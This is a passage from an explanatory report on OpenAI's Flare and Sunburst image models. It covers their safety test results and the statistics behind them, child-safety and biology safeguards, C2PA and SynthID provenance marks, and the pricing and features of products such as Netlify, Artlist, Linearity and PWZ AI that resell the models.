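| Hate | 0.36% | 0.36% | 0.36% |
| Violence and gore | 0.64% | 1.93% | 1.93% |
| Extremism | 0.00% | 0.00% | 2.56% |
| Self-harm | 1.13% | 1.13% | 1.51% |
| Politics | 0.35% | 0.71% | 1.06% |
| Abuse | 1.69% | 2.54% | 2.54% |
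| Violent and nonviolent wrongdoing | 2.86% | 3.27% | 2.45% |
| Other, including religious figures and fakes of real people | 1.64% | 1.53% | 2.08% |

The rates are low for different reasons on sexual and political content. On sexual content, Sunburst drew a safe picture for only 10.4% of the prompts and the safeguards blocked 89.1%, so a fault in the safeguards could let many unsafe pictures through. On political content, Sunburst drew a safe picture 90.4% of the time, which left the safeguards much less to block.

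Wrongdoing was the weakest area, and the only one where both new models did worse than Images 2.0. Of the requests that didn't end in a safe picture, the safeguards blocked about 78% for Sunburst and about 74% for Flare. These rates are close to the overall figure for GIFs, so a low catch rate isn't unique to moving pictures. The safeguards may do less well here partly because the same picture of a person using a tool could suit either a repair manual or a guide to burglary.

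The largest apparent improvement, in extremism from 2.56% to zero, could come from a single unsafe picture, which is far too little evidence that the new models handle extremism better. OpenAI doesn't give the number of prompts in each group, but this one could be as small as 39, in which case 2.56% is one picture.

### How OpenAI tested the differences

OpenAI compared each 2.5 model with Images 2.0 using McNemar's test, which suits cases where two systems receive the same prompts. The test counts only the prompts on which the two systems had different results.

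Suppose the old and new models disagree on 20 prompts. On 15, only the old model showed an unsafe picture, and on 5, only the new one did. If neither model were really safer, each disagreement would be like the toss of a fair coin. With *n* disagreements and *s* as the smaller of the two counts, the chance of a split at least this uneven is

**p = 2 × [C(*n*, 0) + C(*n*, 1) + … + C(*n*, *s*)] ÷ 2ⁿ**

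where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* items out of *n*. For 15 against 5, *p* is about 0.04, just under the usual limit of 0.05. For 14 against 6 it is about 0.12, so one prompt decides whether the result counts as statistically significant.

No difference in the share of unsafe pictures shown met that limit, either overall or for any subject. The fall from 1.64% to 1.09% for Sunburst could therefore be due to chance, as could the increases on wrongdoing. But missing the limit doesn't show that the models are equally safe. Unsafe pictures are rare even in this test, so only a large difference or a much bigger set of prompts would give a clear answer. OpenAI didn't report a test of Flare against Sunburst, and the gap between them is even smaller.

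On the other two outcomes, both 2.5 models differed significantly from Images 2.0 overall. They drew safe pictures more often and needed fewer blocks. OpenAI made 60 comparisons without adjusting for the number, and 12 were significant. About three would have been expected to look significant by chance even if nothing had changed.

These percentages describe attempts to break the rules, so they don't mean that 1.41% of Flare's pictures are unsafe. The number of unsafe pictures in daily use depends on how many people try to make them. If one in 10,000 of the 4 billion images a week began with such a prompt, and 1% of those attempts succeeded, the result would be 4,000 unsafe pictures a week. The one-in-10,000 figure is invented to show how even a rare failure happens often at this scale.

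OpenAI acknowledges that its automatic labels may contain errors, and limits its findings to the safeguards it tested and one fixed set of prompts, which can't include every approach that people will later invent. The findings don't cover version 2.6. In June, Malwarebytes, a security software company, reported on research by the firm Mindgard in which ChatGPT's image filters failed to stop it from producing disturbing pictures of violence. OpenAI told the BBC that it uses several safeguards against this. The Malwarebytes report predates version 2.5 and doesn't measure how common such failures are.

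### Extra checks for child abuse and biology

OpenAI treats sexual images of children more strictly than any other content. Its 2025 safeguards included classifiers for child sexual abuse material (CSAM), and by version 2.5 the company was running several sets of tests for risks involving minors. OpenAI says it reports every instance, including uploads and requests, to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, the American clearing house for such reports, and immediately bans the account.

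Twelve days after Images 2.6, OpenAI published *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse* and released a classifier that other organisations can use to detect child sexual abuse material. The accompanying model card (OpenAI, 2026) covers the classifier's training data, performance across demographic groups, trials with partners and known limitations.

Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026), in *OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*, welcome the model card because platforms have depended on very few classifiers, all opaque, to find previously unidentified abuse images. They argue that test results let people use such a tool as effectively as possible and improve it. Their praise is for a separate classifier, so it isn't evidence of how well Flare and Sunburst are protected. But the same argument applies to image generators, since a developer who knows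 which cases a safeguard misses can add a check for them.

OpenAI also applied its biology protections for "High"-risk models to both 2.5 models, as it had with Images 2.0, although neither reached the High threshold. The safety model checks every input and output against a biological policy written for images. In OpenAI's tests, its recall and its precision, the share of blocked items that actually broke the rules, were comparable to those of the company's text systems, but OpenAI gives no figures for either.

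OpenAI also uses AI models and human reviewers to look for biological misuse after the event, and sometimes suspends accounts that show a continuing pattern. It can therefore suspend an account over images that passed the immediate checks.

### How C2PA metadata and SynthID work together

After an image passes the checks, OpenAI marks it as OpenAI-made in two ways. For version 2.5, it used C2PA metadata and Google DeepMind's SynthID watermark, and it applied SynthID to images from ChatGPT, Codex and the API.

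C2PA stands for the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, the group behind the standard. C2PA metadata is a record stored in the image file that can state which program made the picture and what was done to it. A digital signature ties the record to the file's contents. If someone changes the picture without adding a new signed record, software that checks the signature will find that the record no longer matches the file.

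Anyone can separate the metadata from the picture, which limits its usefulness. OpenAI explained in May that uploads and downloads can lose the metadata, and that resizing, screenshots and changes of file format can break it. The removal is often unintentional. For example, a website may discard the metadata when it shrinks uploads to save space.

SynthID embeds a watermark in the image itself, through small changes that people can't see but a detector can recognise. A screenshot copies the visible picture without its metadata, so the watermark can survive when the C2PA record doesn't. However, the watermark carries much less information. A detector can report that it is present, while an intact C2PA record can give the picture's history.

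| What happens to the picture | C2PA metadata | SynthID |
|---|---|---|
| Someone sends the file unchanged | Remains | Remains |
| A website removes metadata | Lost | Should remain |
| Someone takes a screenshot | Lost | Should remain |
| Someone resizes it or changes the format | May break | Should usually remain |
| Someone blurs or repaints most of it | No longer matches, unless signed again | May be too weak to detect |

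The SynthID column gives what one would expect from a watermark of this kind, since OpenAI's card has no test results for it.

Using both metadata and a watermark makes it more likely that at least one mark survives. In a made-up example, if the metadata lasted in 30% of shared copies and the watermark in 90%, and the losses were independent, at least one would remain in 93% of copies (1 − 0.7 × 0.1). Real losses are partly connected, because repainting most of a picture can damage both marks at once.

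A missing mark doesn't show that a person took the photograph, because the image may have come from another company's model or lost its marks after it was generated. The presence of a mark is stronger evidence, but only of origin, so an advertisement with an intact C2PA record can still make a false claim about the product.

Developers can easily remove the metadata by accident. A program that opens the returned picture, crops eight rows of pixels and saves it again will often drop the metadata. If a designer pastes the original jam jar over a generated breakfast table, the watermark can survive only in the generated part, so a close crop of the jar may have none. Digital Matters advises organisations to keep the labels intact when they publish. For a developer, that means checking the file customers download as well as the one the API returned.

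### Marks in GIF and SVG files

The C2PA standard allows signed records in both GIF and SVG files, but OpenAI may not add one to every such file. Metadata would also be as easy to lose from a GIF as from a PNG, and people constantly copy, shorten and convert GIFs in chat apps.

SynthID is less certain to work in GIFs. Each frame's pixels could carry the watermark, but reducing the frame to 256 colours changes many of them slightly, and the watermark has to survive that as well as any later compression. OpenAI's September statement about SynthID came before the API could produce GIFs, so it isn't evidence that the watermark survives in them.

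An SVG has no pixels to hold an image watermark. Even if the intermediate picture carries a SynthID watermark, its faint changes to the pixels would almost certainly disappear when the authoring model redraws the picture as an SVG. A C2PA record is therefore the more likely mark, but a designer who opens the file in another program and saves it may remove the record without noticing.

A company that must label AI-made graphics can make one GIF and one SVG, check both with a C2PA reader, and check the GIF with a SynthID detector. It should then repeat the checks on the copies its website delivers. For files that lose their marks, a visible caption and a company record of which graphics came from the API are more dependable.

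## Products that adopted the models first

People who don't write code can also use Flare and Sunburst, because other companies build the models into their products. In a design app, for example, a user types a prompt and perhaps uploads a photograph. The app's server sends these to OpenAI with its chosen settings, under the app company's account, and the app shows the user the resulting picture.

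The company between OpenAI and the user makes decisions the user may never see. It can offer both models or only one, hide settings or change their defaults, and shrink or convert the finished file. It also sets its own prices and terms. The user's photographs pass through two companies instead of one, so anyone uploading pictures of an unreleased product has two privacy policies to read.

These companies probably can't retrain the models to suit their customers. According to TrustList, OpenAI's model page for 2.6 Sunburst lists fine-tuning (further training on a customer's own examples) as unsupported. Competing products therefore run the same two models and differ in their controls, their prices and how they handle the results.

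### Linearity

Linearity, a vector design app, reportedly added both models on 14 November 2026, ten days after their release. On 1 December its subscription plans page still listed no OpenAI model, so it is unclear which tasks use Flare or Sunburst, or whether users can choose between them.

Linearity charges for AI features in credits. The Pro plan costs $10 a month and includes 600 credits, while Studio starts at $30 with 4,875, and annual billing lowers both prices. Subscribers can spend the credits in the Design, Vector Asset and Image modes, but the plans page doesn't list a price per image. Linearity's *Why do AI plans cost more?* explains that actions needing more processing use more credits. Subscribers who run out can keep drawing by hand, but have to wait or upgrade before starting another AI action that needs credits.

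Linearity may have less use for OpenAI's SVG output than most design apps do. On 24 September it added two models from QuiverAI that generate vector graphics, and its Auto Trace tool already turns ordinary pictures into editable shapes.

### Netlify's AI Gateway

Netlify hosts websites and web apps, so its customers are mostly developers. It made both models available on 4 November, the day OpenAI released them, as it announced in *GPT Image 2.6 Sunburst and Flare now available in AI Gateway*.

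An AI gateway relays requests between a developer's program and the companies that run AI models. Without one, the developer opens an OpenAI account and gets an API key, a secret code OpenAI uses to identify whom to bill. The developer must store the key safely, since anyone who copies it can spend the account's money.

To use the models through Netlify's gateway, a developer writes a Netlify Function, a small program that runs on Netlify's servers, and calls the models from it with OpenAI's SDK (its ready-made code library). The developer names gpt-image-2.6-flare or gpt-image-2.6-sunburst in the request but doesn't manage an API key. Netlify says only that the gateway handles this "automatically". Gateways usually give the SDK a different address so that requests reach the gateway first, then add their own key and forward the requests to OpenAI.

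Netlify's announcement doesn't explain billing. OpenAI charges the account that owns the API key, so developers without their own key presumably pay Netlify, which pays OpenAI. Netlify's price could differ from OpenAI's token rates, so developers should check it before moving a large job there.

The models also work in three special kinds of Netlify function. Background Functions suit images that take a long time to generate, because they can keep running after the visitor's browser stops waiting. Scheduled Functions run at set times, so a shop could regenerate its catalogue images overnight. Edge Functions run on servers close to the visitor, which reduces the time a request takes to reach Netlify but not the time OpenAI takes to generate the image.

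Developers can also save money by using Netlify's caching and rate limiting. If a site stores a generated banner and shows it to 10,000 visitors, the developer pays for one picture. A rate limit restricts how many requests a visitor can make. Without one, someone could use a public prompt box to request 1,000 square pictures at max quality, which would cost about $211 at OpenAI's standard rates, assuming version 2.5's token counts.

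Netlify doesn't list individual 2.6 features, but complexity, markup, SVG and GIF output should all work if the gateway forwards requests unchanged. A developer can check each with one small test.

### Artlist

Artlist licenses music and footage to video makers and sells access to AI tools. By 8 November, four days after the release, it offered both models for generating and editing images, along with separate GIF and SVG options. Artlist (2026) describes the controls in enough detail to compare them with OpenAI's API.

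| | OpenAI's API | Artlist |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | Low to max | Low to high |
| Complexity | Three levels, high by default | Three levels, medium by default, under the name "Reasoning" |
| Shape | Any shape up to three times as long as it is wide | Seven presets, up to 16:9 |
| Background | Opaque or transparent | Opaque |
| Showing where to edit | Words, a mask or markup | Words |
| GIF | 2 to 16 frames | 2 to 12 frames, up to 400 pixels |
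| Reference images | Up to 16 | Up to 16 |

Some of these limits could give users the wrong idea about the models. OpenAI's API accepts a transparent background for 2.6, but Artlist's version does not, and Artlist tells customers who need a cut-out to use 2.5 because 2.6 "always renders an opaque background". Artlist also offers the two highest quality levels only for 2.5, though 2.6 has them too.

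The lower default for complexity may be an improvement for people who mostly edit, given OpenAI's advice against starting at high for small changes.

Artlist charges the same for Flare and Sunburst. For the smallest size, which it calls 1K, the prices in credits are:

| Quality | New picture | Edit | SVG | GIF of nine frames |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 50 | 70 | 50 | 450 |
| Medium | 90 | 100 | 90 | 810 |
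| High | 100 | 120 | 100 | 900 |

The SVG price doesn't depend on size. The GIF column shows Artlist's price per frame for animations made from a prompt, multiplied by nine, the API's default number of frames. Artlist also lists prices for "editing" GIFs, but elsewhere on the same page it describes GIFs as "prompt-only". A customer who wants to animate an existing mascot should check that the option exists before buying credits.

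Artlist's prices give customers less incentive to draft at low quality than OpenAI's token rates give developers. Going by version 2.5's token counts, a developer who drops from high to low quality saves 89% of the output cost of a square picture, while an Artlist customer who does the same saves half, even if Artlist's own costs fall sharply.

Artlist recommends trying out ideas with Flare at medium quality, then running the best one on Sunburst with quality and reasoning set to high. Five small drafts at 90 credits each and a final 4K picture at 190 would cost 640 credits, compared with 1,140 for six 4K pictures at high quality.

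Artlist also warns that the same prompt won't produce the same picture twice, so a customer who reuses a favorite draft's prompt in Sunburst would get a different composition. It is safer to give Sunburst the draft itself and ask for an edit, which at 4K costs 200 credits instead of 190. The edit may still change details, but it starts from the picture the customer chose.

Some Artlist subscribers have a reason to stay with gpt-image-2. Three plans include unlimited images from that model at low and medium quality, while every image from 2.5 or 2.6 uses credits. The plans will have to change when OpenAI shuts gpt-image-2 down in February.

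### PWZ AI

PWZ AI is a website that sells access to AI models. An undated listing for PWZ's 2.6 service was on Vibed Market, an app directory, by 1 December. Users choose Flare or Sunburst, set quality and complexity, and download a PNG, SVG or GIF. The listing is named "GPT Image 2.6", so people could think they are dealing with OpenAI when their pictures go to PWZ first.

At PWZ, a standard picture costs 5 to 50 credits, an SVG up to 40 and a GIF up to 30. New users get 50 free credits, enough for one to ten standard pictures. PWZ's most expensive GIF costs less than its most expensive still, whereas a nine-frame GIF at Artlist costs nine times as much as a small still of the same quality. This doesn't show which service is cheaper, because the two companies' credits aren't worth the same amount of money. But for someone who mainly wants GIFs, the price of a finished animation is a more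 useful comparison than the price of a still.

### How quickly the products moved and what they passed on

| Product | Earliest date | Choice of model | New 2.6 functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Netlify AI Gateway | 4 November | Yes, in code | Not listed, probably all |
| Artlist | By 8 November | Yes | Complexity, GIF, SVG |
| Linearity | 14 November, unconfirmed | Unknown | Unknown |
| PWZ AI | By 1 December | Yes | Complexity, GIF, SVG |

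Adoption on release day has a precedent. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI's image models are now inside Adobe's Firefly*, reported on 8 September that Adobe had put both 2.5 models into Firefly, its AI image studio, on the day OpenAI released them. Adobe probably had advance notice, since large companies rarely change a product within hours. Netlify may have needed less preparation, because the 2.6 models use the same two Images API addresses as their predecessors. A gateway that already supported the 2.5 models might only have had to accept two new model names.

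The dates are also biased towards companies that announce which models they adopt. A shop that switched its internal catalogue software to Flare on 5 November would have had no reason to publish a page about it. Adding a model to a menu is also a small commitment. Artlist still sells gpt-image-2 and both 2.5 models alongside the new pair, so its quick adoption shows that it expected demand, not that it found 2.6 better.

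Markup is the only new function that neither Artlist nor PWZ AI mentions offering, probably because it takes more work to add. A product can offer the complexity setting through a menu with three options, but markup requires a drawing tool that works on phones and computers. Until more products build one, people who want to circle an object in an image will have to use ChatGPT or write their own software.

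### What the partners' praise is worth

OpenAI says the startup Town uses the API for animated characters. In the launch announcement, the first use OpenAI suggests for GIFs is animating "a brand mascot or character". OpenAI chose the Town example and benefits if other companies copy it, so the example shows that someone found a use for the feature but, like the lantern animation, it doesn't show how reliably the feature works.

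Companies that resell the models have a similar interest. Artlist promises that quality "holds over many rounds of revision instead of degrading" and calls the models' lettering "near-perfect", but gives no test for either claim. The first claim is stronger than anything OpenAI has shown and is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's warning about consistency. Higgsfield AI's praise for Flare in September deserves the same caution.

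The PWZ AI listing on Vibed Market warns that results "are not always exact" and tells users to check logos, labels, colours, packaging and small text before publishing. This admission is more believable than a sales claim because a company selling product pictures gains little from making it, except perhaps fewer complaints.

Artlist's list of limitations is useful for the same reason, especially on SVG files, which lack independent tests. Artlist warns that detailed scenes "come out simplified" and can take several minutes. It doesn't say how many files it tried, and some of the delay could come from its own servers. But OpenAI's two-step method is likely to simplify detailed scenes, and a designer who needs more than a flat logo should allow extra time.
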